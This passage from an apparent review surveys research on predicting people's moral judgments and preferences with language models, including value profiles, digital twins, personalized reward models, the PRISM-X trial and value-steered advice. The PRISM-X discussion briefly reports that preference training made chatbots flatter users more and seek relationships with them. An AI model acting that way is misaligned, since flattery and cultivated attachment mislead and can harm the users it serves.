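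In a separate experiment, Hu and Collier used data from 600 respondents to a 2012 American election survey. They chose 21 questions, some of which persona variables predicted well and others badly, and compared the predictions of models given persona prompts with a regression fitted to the respondents' real answers. One 70-billion-parameter model recovered 81% of the regression's R². If the regression explained 50% of the differences in answers to a question, the model's predictions would explain about 40%. Where the regression explained less than 10%, the predictions often explained nothing.

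These models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. A better model might find combinations of variables that a simple regression misses, but it cannot extract information that a persona does not contain. The 0.5% to 10.6% range describes the raters, so it does not depend on which model is used.

### Usable information

Accuracy is a crude measure of what a description adds, because it changes only when the model's favourite answer changes. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, therefore also look at the probability that a model gives to each possible answer. The loss on one rating is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, so confident mistakes cost a lot. The usable information in a description is the amount by which it reduces the average loss on new ratings:

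usable information = average loss without the description − average loss with it

Suppose people split evenly on whether a joke is toxic. A model with no information about Ana gives each answer a probability of 50%, so its log loss is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A second model is given her past ratings. It assigns 70% to one answer and is right in 70% of such cases, so its average loss is 0.61 nats. The past ratings contain about 0.08 nats of usable information and raise accuracy from 50% to 70%.

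We can roughly convert this measure into variance explained. For normally distributed ratings, *I* nats correspond to an R² of 1 − e^(−2*I*), which gives 15% for Ana's joke. The exact figure is 16%, so the formula is a fair guide even for yes-or-no answers. This R² measures differences between people on a single case, as do most of the figures for value scores.

The amount of usable information in a description depends on the model. A description that the model cannot interpret contains none, even if a human reader could learn a lot from it.

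### Turning past ratings into a profile

Sorensen and colleagues use two language models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads some of a person's ratings and writes a free-text value profile, a bulleted list of values and beliefs that might explain them. The decoder reads the profile and a new case, and gives a probability for each possible answer. In the main results, the encoder is Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers prompt but do not train further. They train the decoder, the smaller Gemma 2 9B, on ratings from half of the people and test it on ratings from the other half.

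They trained a separate decoder for each of four inputs: the profile, the demographic facts, the past ratings themselves, and no information about the person. Training the last one is a clear improvement on Hu and Collier's method because it lets the comparison model learn how people usually answer, so the measured benefit of a description doesn't come merely from explaining the task.

The table shows how often each decoder's top answer was right. "Past ratings" means up to 32 of the person's ratings (16 for toxicity and 8 in the last two rows).

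| What was rated | No information | Demographics | Profile | Past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions, United States (OpinionQA) | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Toxicity of conversations (DICES) | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Moral considerations (ValuePrism) | 59.2% | none available | 77.3% | 77.9% |
| Political opinions, Britain | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.8% | 27.9% |
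| Preferred chatbot answers | 56.6% | 58.6% | 60.4% | 58.0% |

The last two datasets have fewer than 10,000 ratings each, too few to train the decoders well, so their small differences mean little. Usable information is easier to interpret for the four large datasets.

| What was rated | Demographics | Profile | Past ratings | Share of past-rating information kept by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
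| Political opinions, United States | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| Toxicity | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| Moral considerations | none available | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

Past ratings contained the most information, and the profiles kept over 70% of it. Excluding the moral considerations, which are a special case, the translation formula gives an R² of about 15% to 27% for past ratings and 11% to 21% for profiles. A few dozen ratings therefore predict a person's next rating on the same task much better than value scores usually predict a single act.

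Demographics were clearly helpful only for predicting American political opinions, where they did slightly better than the profiles. But the demographics in that dataset include party and political ideology, which are closer to opinions than to facts such as age or sex. Ideology alone raised accuracy from 52.0% to 59.2%, while the variables the researchers class as identity raised it only to 53.3%. For hate speech, a single past rating contained more usable information (0.016 nats) than eighteen background variables combined.

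The quality of a profile also depends on the model that writes it. When the smaller Gemma models wrote the profiles for toxicity, the decoder predicted worse than it did with no information. Current models are much stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they might keep more than 70%.

A profile could work as a code, with odd phrases that help the decoder but don't mean what they appear to mean. To check this, Sorensen and colleagues showed Gemini a case, two profiles and the two sets of predicted answers, and had it match each profile to its answers. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had picked the profiles whose predictions differed most, which made the task easier, but the results suggest that the decoder responds to the ordinary meaning of the text. A user could therefore read such a profile and correct it, which is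 hard to do with a list of 32 ratings.

The test uses new people but sometimes repeats questions from training. For American opinions and toxicity, people in the training half had rated the same cases as those in the test half, so the decoder could learn, for instance, how people who favour gun rights answer a particular question about taxes. A chatbot would have no such data for a question nobody had answered before.

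### Moral ratings that no individual gave

The "raters" in ValuePrism are not people, even though its moral considerations look like the most relevant data for predicting moral judgments and show by far the largest gains. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) collected 31,000 short descriptions of situations that people had typed into an online demonstration of a moral-judgment system. They then had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation and state whether each consideration supports the act, opposes it or could do either. For example, if someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the act and the friend's well-being supports it.

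The later study treats each value, right or duty as a single rater. The ratings for "honesty", for example, are GPT-4's statements about whether honesty supports or opposes various acts. The "ground truth" profile, with which the decoder reached 80.1% accuracy, is just the name of the value, right or duty. The decoder is given the word "honesty" and has to work out what honesty implies for a given act. This is a sensible task for a language model, but it does not involve predicting any individual's moral judgment.

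The data are sound. When three human annotators checked the entries, all three approved of 91% of the considerations and 87% of the stated directions. The entries show which values most people recognise in a case and which side each value favours. But two people can accept all of that and still disagree, as the example of Clara and David showed. A real person also has to weigh many values at once, whereas each rater in ValuePrism has only one. The 94% is therefore not evidence that moral judgments are especially easy to predict.

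### Whether a few types of people are enough

If people fall into a few types, a developer might only need to find out which type a user belongs to. To look for such types, Sorensen and colleagues picked 100 profiles at random and calculated how well each one predicted each person's ratings. They then searched for the set of two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when they matched each person to the best-fitting profile in the set. They assigned each new person to the group whose profile best predicted that person's past ratings.

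Two groups kept 60% of the information in past ratings for toxicity and 51% for American political opinions. The paper's detailed results list 56% for political opinions, and the table uses that figure.

| What was rated | Two groups | Four groups | Eight groups | Own profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| Political opinions, United States | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
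| Hate speech | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| Moral considerations | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

For toxicity and political opinions, sorting people into eight groups worked at least as well as writing a separate profile for each person. The grouping method gives each person the group profile that has already predicted their ratings best. The encoder writes an individual profile without any check on what the decoder will predict from it, so the profile can be more detailed but slightly wrong, and less useful than a rougher one that fits.

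The two toxicity groups differ mainly in how much offensive language they tolerate. This is largely a person effect, so it does not predict which of two conversations someone will find worse. With four groups, finer differences appear, such as whether people think context and intent matter. For political opinions, one of the two groups was almost entirely conservative and the other mostly liberal, although the method had no access to anyone's ideology.

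Raters did not group well for hate speech or the moral considerations, though Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right groups. The result is less surprising for the moral considerations, because the raters there are some 4,000 different values, rights and duties, and there is no reason to expect these to fall into a handful of types. Hate speech is therefore the only large set of human ratings that clearly needs more detail than a few types provide. The hate speech profiles include details such as tolerance of profanity or discomfort with stereotypes.

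These results show that a few dimensions can predict a person's ratings well on some tasks, but the dimensions came from the ratings themselves. The encoder wrote that a person had a "narrow definition of toxicity" after it had processed that person's ratings of toxic conversations. Such a profile summarises judgments, as scores from the Moral Foundations Vignettes do. Its success does not show that ten values or five foundations, measured in advance with general questions, would predict the same ratings.

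### Beating the most common answer

The gains in these studies depend heavily on the comparison model. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) used the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about topics such as religion, politics and trust. The researchers gave models up to 200 of a person's answers as plain statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death", and had them predict the same person's answers to 39 other questions. The table shows accuracy for 800 people on the simpler version of the task, which merges answers that differ only in degree.

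| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 200 answers | 63.5% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| Small model trained on other people's answers | 74.7% |

GPT-4o scored almost nine points higher with the 200 answers than with no information about the person. Always choosing the most common answer worldwide would still have scored higher. Without training, the model poorly predicted what people usually say, and some of its apparent gain from personal information may have come from correcting that error.

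The trained model's accuracy is a better indication of how much information the answers contain. It was almost ten points more accurate than always predicting the most common answer, close to the ten-point gain from past ratings in OpinionQA. Some of this gain must reflect differences between countries, since a person's answers are strong clues to where they live. The method in the fifth row uses no language model. It finds the survey respondents who gave the most similar answers and predicts the answer most of them gave. But it needs a huge survey, and its accuracy fell to 70.4% when it had only 1,600 respondents to search.

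The benefit also varied by subject. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 37.2% without information to 72.8% with 200 answers for religious values, and from 65.5% to 77.8% for ethical norms. For economic values, it stayed at 58%. People's views on religion and sexual ethics tend to be correlated, but GPT-4o could evidently infer little from their other answers about their views on competition or income differences.

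*DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey but trains a small model on demographics alone. The model predicts a respondent's answers to sixteen value questions from eleven facts, including country, age, religion, income and occupation. It reached 48.6% accuracy on people with new combinations of these facts, about the same as the much larger GPT-4o (48.5%). The figure is probably too favourable, because before training and testing the researchers dropped every case in which people with identical profiles disagreed, about 9% of the samples. The filter could not detect disagreement for the roughly two thirds of samples whose profiles nobody else shared.

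Accuracy in this study was lowest on the questions people disagreed about most (disagreement and accuracy correlated at −0.857), which are the questions where a developer most needs to know something about the individual. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles capture people's roles in society and not their individual psychology.

### Two hours of interview

Interviews might reveal information that no questionnaire item covers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting with their life stories. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered it again two weeks later. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, to predict the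 first set of answers. The researchers withheld from the model the answers it had to predict and removed test questions that overlapped closely with the interview or with other survey questions.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (most common answer in the sample) | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
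| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Even with a 2026 model, using demographics was only about one point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. This supports the view that the personas in earlier studies failed partly because they contained too little information, not only because the models were weak. Surveys and interviews each added about ten points, and together they added more than thirteen. Training a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions raised accuracy further, to 75.2%.

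Researchers often divide such figures by people's own consistency. On that scale, always choosing the most common answer reaches 75% without any knowledge of the individual, and the best untrained model reaches 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5). Measuring improvement over the most common answer is more informative. The model covers 13.5 of the 20.2 points between that baseline and people's own consistency, or about two thirds, while demographics cover about a twentieth.

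Even two thirds is too high, because a person's second answer is as noisy as the first. Suppose everyone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time. If asked twice, they will give the same answer only 79% of the time, but a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right 88% of the time. People's consistency is therefore a useful benchmark, but a model can exceed it.

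Some of the success also comes from finding answers in the interviews, which directly contained the answer to about one test question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. This helps a developer whose users talk about themselves, but it differs from deriving judgments from a person's general values. Removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy by only about two points, to 67.1%.

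The participants also played five games with real payments, such as dividing a sum with a stranger, and the interview and survey did not improve predictions of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with the interview and survey together, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so they were consistent enough to leave room for better predictions. The model tended to predict more selfish and rational choices than people made.

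### When the new questions are about something else

Researchers call a model that simulates a particular person a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset for building them, with answers from over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. Twins built from this dataset predicted held-out answers 87% as accurately as people's own repeated answers did.

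Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave these twins a much harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Few of the new questions closely resembled the ones used to build the twins. The table shows accuracy, which is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale. It also shows the correlation across people between the twins' and the people's answers to each question, averaged over the questions.

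| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (same prompt for everyone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers achieve an accuracy of 0.629, so high accuracy on this measure is not impressive. The correlations are more informative because they reflect differences between people. The twins' correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 4% of the variance, compared with 2% for demographics. Even this may slightly overstate the twins' performance. A model given the same prompt for everyone should be unable to tell people apart, but it reached a correlation of 0.080, probably because participants in some experiments saw different versions of a question.

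Noise in people's answers explains only a little of this weakness. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that such a correlation depends on both how predictable people are and how good the model is. If the new answers were as reliable as those to a typical sacrificial dilemma (0.66), correcting for noise would raise the correlation to about 0.24, or 6% of the variance. If their reliability were 0.4, the corrected correlation would still be only 0.31.

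The contrast with Park and colleagues may partly reflect their newer model and their use of the share of exact matches as the measure, but the similarity between old and new questions probably matters most. Park and colleagues predicted social attitudes from other social attitudes and from long conversations about life and society. Peng and colleagues moved from personality tests and reasoning problems to job applications and news articles. The economic games in Park and colleagues' study were also unlike the information the model had, and adding an interview did not improve its predictions for those games. This pattern fits the evidence that many opinions are stable but specific to one issue.

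### Where value scores would fit

None of these studies isolates how much a person's scores on Schwartz's values or the moral foundations contribute to the prediction. The World Values Survey mostly asks for opinions on particular subjects, and the twins were based on hundreds of answers of many kinds. Poole and Jahanbakhsh give a model real Schwartz scores, but their work is about tailoring answers to users.

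Sorensen and colleagues' design could easily include value scores. Researchers would have the raters fill in Schwartz's questionnaire, train another decoder on the nineteen scores, and compare its loss with the other decoders' losses. This would show directly how much of the information in past ratings a typology keeps.

As a rough guess from the R² figures in psychology, a full values questionnaire might give a model about as much information as one earlier rating on the same task. Schwartz's values typically explain 2% to 5% of the differences between people in a single act, which corresponds to 0.010 to 0.026 nats. A single past rating provided 0.016 to 0.025 nats in the three large datasets with human raters. The matching moral foundation explains 3% to 10% of the differences in a single act, so it might provide as much information as roughly one to three earlier ratings. These estimates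 compare different acts and methods, and a language model might use the scores better than a weighted sum does, for instance by working out which values a case involves.

This comparison leaves out a disadvantage of past ratings, which is that a developer needs new ones for every subject. Ana's opinion of one toxic joke is unlikely to help with her question about a family funeral, but her tradition score might. A fair test of a typology would therefore hold back whole subjects, for example by giving the model a person's ratings of toxic jokes and having it predict their judgments about promises or funerals. Any advantage of value scores over past ratings should appear in such a test.

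## Preference dimensions learned from people's choices

Psychologists set the dimensions of a value typology before anyone fills in the questionnaire, but researchers can also infer dimensions from the choices people make. AI developers do this with choices between two answers to the same question. A model with a few learned dimensions predicted real people's choices 2 to 10 percentage points more accurately than a model that makes the same predictions for everyone. But when people tried chatbots tuned to their own earlier choices, they liked them only slightly better than a chatbot tuned to everyone's choices.

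### Two people, one pair of answers

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, which scores answers. They fit the scores to people's choices between pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula that Blumenau and Lauderdale used for the severity of moral violations. The chatbot then learns to give answers with high scores. Developers usually train one reward model for everybody, so if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, the chatbot learns to give everybody the first answer.

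Three groups proposed the same personal version at about the same time: Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*; Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*; and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*. Each answer has a few features, each person has a weight for every feature, and the person's score for an answer is the weighted sum:

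score = (weight₁ × feature₁) + (weight₂ × feature₂) + …

This is the same formula that predicts judgments from value scores, but with features of the answer in place of the relevance of values. Unlike with values, nobody names the features or asks people for their weights.

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask a chatbot whether to miss a cousin's wedding for a work deadline. Answer A is two blunt sentences, and answer B is long and sympathetic. Ana gives brevity a weight of 0.5 and warmth 1.0, while Ben gives brevity 1.0 and warmth 0.2.

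| | Brevity | Warmth | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

Answer B leads by 2 points for Ana, so the formula gives her an 88% chance of choosing it. Answer A leads by 1.4 points for Ben, so he has an 80% chance of choosing it. A single model that used the average of their weights would score A at 1.5 and B at 1.8 and predict B for both, which is probably wrong for Ben.

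The person effect cancels out in such choices, as it does in Blumenau and Lauderdale's comparisons. Any real gain over a good common model must therefore come from differences in how people rank the answers.

The accuracy of the common model doesn't show how much a personal model could improve on it. If 60% of choices between two answers go to A, the other 40% may come from people who always prefer B, or they may be noise that no personal model could predict.

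### Learning the features and a new person's weights

The training data form a large table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. Most cells are empty because nobody judges more than a few pairs. A neural network takes a question and an answer and produces the features. Training adjusts the network and each person's weights together to fit the recorded choices. The number of features has to stay small because, Barreto and colleagues warn, with too many the system may become a separate reward model for each person and learn nothing that applies to anyone else.

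Training also has to take into account who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights to the features of a common reward model, but this predicted no better than the common model itself. Such features describe what makes an answer better in general (the case effect) and may contain little about how people's preferences differ.

For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights need estimating. If Clara chooses answer A in the example, she gives up 3 points of warmth for 2 points of brevity. If she likes both, her weight for brevity is probably more than one and a half times her weight for warmth. But she might dislike warmth, and a second choice, between answers that differ only in warmth, would help show whether she does. Logistic regression finds the weights that make all her choices most probable. Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty on large weights,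 like the one in the elastic net.

Some pairs are more informative than others, so Shenfeld and colleagues always show the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given the current estimate of the person's weights. In their simulations, choices on 15 pairs selected this way were as useful as choices on more than 40 random pairs.

So few choices are sufficient because the features are shared. Training a separate reward model for each person works badly. In *EXACT* (2026), such models correctly predicted 50% to 59% of choices in a dataset with about 20 comparisons per person, where guessing would get 50%. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports that models trained on individual users did worse on a product-review task than one trained on the whole population.

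### Simulated users

Much of the evidence that a few features are enough to predict a person's choices comes from simulated users. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and created users who like or dislike each one. Their model learned 32 features of its own. After ten choices from each of 500 new simulated users, it predicted about 70% of their choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten choices in a prompt, did no better than guessing.

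Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to simulate 84 users, each with two traits from a short list, such as a preference for concise answers or for elaborate ones. They also used language models to simulate the participants of a real survey, and found that using more than about six features brought little further improvement when each user supplied 40 choices. Bose and colleagues used PersonalLLM, a dataset in which each simulated user is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models.

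Tests like these show that the method can recover a simple structure when there is one, but not that people's preferences have one, because the researchers built the structure into the data. Ten dimensions are bound to be enough for users who are mixtures of ten reward models. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users also never contradict themselves, and none has the kind of idiosyncratic opinion that Lauderdale and colleagues found to be so common in politics.

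### Real people

Bose and colleagues also tested their model on two groups of real people. One group were paid workers who had chosen between summaries of Reddit posts. The other came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted the choices of people whose choices were not used in training. The Reddit rows differ in how many choices each worker in the training data supplied.

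| Data | New people | Choices from each | Common model | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 choices per training worker | 20 real | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 choices per training worker | 20 real | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 real | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

Real people are much harder to predict than simulated ones. In the two Reddit rows, the common model's accuracy rose by four points when it had more training data, and the benefit of personal weights shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4. Some of the original benefit evidently came from comparing personal weights with a less accurate common model.

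The ten-point gain on PRISM is remarkably large for four choices per person, and it may not replicate. Two other personal methods that Bose and colleagues tested on the same new people did worse than the common model. Newer work such as *One Adapts to Any* (2026) still relies on PRISM and the same 40 Reddit workers, so the evidence from real people comes from few sources.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether people like answers adapted to their preferences. They had 28 volunteers make 15 choices, estimated each volunteer's weights, and then showed them 15 pairs of answers, one GPT-4o's default and the other adapted to their weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%), even though the features came from simulated users. But no volunteer saw answers adapted to someone else's weights. If most people dislike something about GPT-4o's default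 style, they would also have preferred a change that suits everyone.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran a trial that included the missing control. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and had each talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary model, one had a description of the participant in its prompt, one was trained on everyone's PRISM choices, and one was trained the same way but also learned a personal setting for each participant. That setting is a weighted combination of shared components, so it relies on the same assumption as the reward models above.

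Participants preferred both trained chatbots to the other two, but the personal one had only a marginal advantage over the one trained on everybody's choices. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what people in general like. Some preferences may have changed over the two years. The shared chatbot is also partly personalized, because people with different tastes tend to ask different questions, and a model can learn which kind of answer suits which question. Even so, this comparison is better evidence about the value of personal weights than any simulation.

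The trial also gives a direct reason to distrust simulated users. GPT-4o simulated each participant in a copy of the experiment, and its choices ranked the four chatbots roughly as the real participants had. But it predicted individual judgments far less accurately than should be possible given how consistent people's own judgments were. Along with its benefits, training made the chatbots flatter users more and seek more of a relationship with them. People reward this behaviour in a short test, but it may harm them later.

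### Demographics, stated preferences and topics

Before their conversations, the PRISM participants rated how important various qualities of a chatbot were to them, on a scale from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 with little spread, so these ratings hardly distinguished one person from another. Participants differed much more on whether a chatbot should reflect their values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. After each conversation, they rated the same qualities as reasons for the choice they had just made, and these ratings correlated only weakly with the earlier ones. Kirk and colleagues note that the design of the task may partly explain this. The weak correlation still resembles Hanel's result for students' values and their feelings about concrete acts.

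Demographics partly predicted what people talked about. Older participants, for instance, brought up elections and travel more often than younger ones. Of the associations between demographic groups and topics, 11% were significant at the 1% level. But people from very different backgrounds also asked nearly identical questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People who asked such similar questions still differed in which answers they preferred.

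Giving a chatbot a user's demographics may not help it with such differences, because a model can match a group well on average and still be wrong about each of its members. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that demographic profiles brought five of seven models closer to the average values of the user's group, but did so by pulling all answers towards that average.

Preferences also depended on the topic. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in ones where participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Weights estimated from someone's questions about recipes may therefore poorly predict which answers they would prefer about abortion.

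No chatbot suited everyone. In the American sample, the most popular one would be chosen 45% of the time from a set of four, compared with 25% for a random choice. Differences between people may explain only part of the other 55%, because a good model sometimes gives a bad answer and people's choices are noisy. The PRISM data can't separate these causes, because participants wrote their own questions and almost never judged the same answers as each other.

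For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median participant made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 questions, so researchers can estimate how much people disagree about the answers to a given question, but not how much of that disagreement is noise.

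### Theory-based dimensions applied to chatbot answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested dimensions that come from theory. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel describe cultural differences on two scales, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. Zhang's team wrote 60 everyday requests, such as one for a wedding toast, and several answers to each, most of which varied along one of these scales. Representative samples from the same five countries, totaling 15,000 people, then chose their preferred answers to 20 of the requests.

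The countries hardly differed on the two scales, although Inglehart and Welzel developed them to explain differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday requests are not political enough to reveal those differences. With 3,000 people per country, the study is unlikely to have missed a large difference by chance.

They also report large differences between individuals within each country, but the evidence for this is weaker. Each person saw about seven requests per scale, assuming the requests were split equally between the two scales. The main analysis excluded every choice of the Llama model's standard answer, which Americans preferred 61% of the time, so a typical American had about three choices left per scale. If people chose at random among the remaining answers, their scores, which range from 0 to 1, would have a standard deviation of about 0.24. Scores would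 therefore vary widely even if everyone had the same values.

A method can learn preference dimensions only from differences among the answers people choose between. When a model produced four answers to a request in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases and survival values in 30%. Asking the model for four answers that represent diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. If no answer mentions faith, a devout user cannot show that she would have preferred one that did, and no method can learn a weight for faith. Finding only a few dimensions may therefore mean that the answers were too similar to reveal how people differ.

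To test whether this affects learning, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the answers that best expressed a given value, and trained models on those choices. Models trained on ordinary answers from PRISM expressed the value hardly more than before. Models trained on deliberately varied answers expressed it more than the original model did in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o made the choices, the test shows what a model can learn from the data, not what people prefer.

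### Learned dimensions or a typology

None of these studies tested both a values questionnaire and learned weights on the same people, so their accuracy can only be compared indirectly. Value scores that explain 5% of the differences between people would correctly predict 57% of choices on a pair that divides people evenly, 7 points better than guessing. On a pair where 61% of people choose the same option, they would do only about 1 point better than always predicting the majority's choice. This range of about 1 to 7 points overlaps with the 2 to 10 points that Bose and colleagues found.

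Learned weights can cover preferences that no typology includes. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label their features, and the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". In PRISM, longer answers scored higher and refusals scored lower. A person's score for benevolence or security doesn't obviously predict whether they like short answers, though it might matter more when two answers give opposite advice about a family quarrel.

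Typologies are much easier to interpret than learned features. A score for tradition means roughly the same thing in every study, but a learned feature is only a number from a network until someone names it. The name can also be somewhat arbitrary. In the example with Ana and Ben, we could replace brevity and warmth with their sum and their difference, adjust everyone's weights, and get exactly the same predictions. We cannot tell from the choices alone which pair of features is real, so a label such as "warmth" may reflect how the researchers set up the model as much as it reflects people.

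Some learned components are topics rather than values or tastes. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a reward model divided into components that people can interpret fairly well. One covers requests for legal advice, and another covers problems with cooking or home repairs. A developer can learn little from a weight on a topic about what the person wants from the answer. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a language model instead proposes the dimensions in words. One of its dimensions for choices between actions runs from individualistic to collectivist, which is close to what a psychologist might have suggested.

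A readable list can also look more complete than it is. For *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 people looked at pairs of chatbot answers and picked reasons for a choice somebody else had made. They picked "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time, so 21 categories covered more than 90% of the reasons. But they were guessing at another person's motives, and even a complete list of reasons doesn't show which one will decide a particular person's next choice.

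Dimensions found in moral choices raise a similar problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) analyses human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. One ranking, which favours vulnerable people, accounts for 59% of the comparisons, and another, which favours people of high status, accounts for 26%. These are shares of comparisons, not people, so the same person might protect a child in one case and a doctor in the next. A single fixed set of weights would describe that person badly.

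Schwartz's questionnaire scores a user on every value before they have asked anything, but a developer still needs other people's judgments to estimate how the values affect judgments of each case. Learning a user's weights instead requires thousands of choices from other people to find the features, then about four to fifty from each new user. A user can make some of those choices during ordinary conversations, but the early predictions will be little better than the common model's.

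Neither approach has a good record on new topics. Barreto and colleagues' learned features still worked on answers written by different language models, but the users were simulated and the questions were of the same general kind. Inglehart and Welzel's scales came from survey questions about topics such as God and abortion, and they no longer distinguished countries when the subject was wedding toasts and travel tips.

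A developer could combine value questionnaires with learned features. Barreto and colleagues note that adding hand-made features to the learned ones should be easy. One such feature could measure how strongly an answer expresses a particular value. The user's questionnaire score for that value would give an initial estimate of the feature's weight, which would be updated with each choice the user made.

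## Steering AI answers with a person's value scores

Developers can use value scores to steer a language model's output towards chosen values, without predicting anyone's judgments. A user who cares most about independence then gets different advice from one who cares most about tradition. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried this with Schwartz's nineteen values and found that steered answers express the user's priorities more strongly. Their study leaves open whether the advice suits the user any better.

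### From questionnaire to advice

Poole and Jahanbakhsh started with scores from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans who had completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Many people had similar profiles (sets of nineteen value scores), so the researchers picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight for each possible top value. They also had language models write 1,501 scenarios in which two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle conflict. In one, somebody has won a six-month residency to document street vendors, but three elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins depend on their help. Each scenario ends with an open-ended request for advice.

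For each query, a language model rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the user's centred score and takes the two values with the highest products as its targets. It also notes up to two relevant values that the user ranks below their own average. If no value is relevant, as with a factual question, it leaves the answer unchanged.

Suppose Ana and Ben, the invented respondents from the first section, both write, "My father wants me to take over the family bakery, but I've been offered a better-paid job abroad. What should I do?" The calculation below uses the four values they were scored on.

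| Value | Relevance | Ana's score | Ana's product | Ben's score | Ben's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Self-direction–action | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Benevolence–caring | 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.75 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Power–resources | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

Ana's targets are caring and self-direction, and Ben's are tradition and caring. Ben will probably get advice to stay. Ana's advice is harder to predict, because self-direction favours the job abroad and caring may favour either choice. In the weighted-sum formula, the sign of a value's relevance showed which choice the value favoured. Here relevance shows only that the value matters, so the language model has to infer which choice it favours. The model can use every detail of the query to do so, but its interpretation of caring for a father may differ from Ana's. Poole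 and Jahanbakhsh also acknowledge that the same scenario may bring different values to mind for different people, while their relevance ratings are the same for everyone.

### Three ways to steer the model

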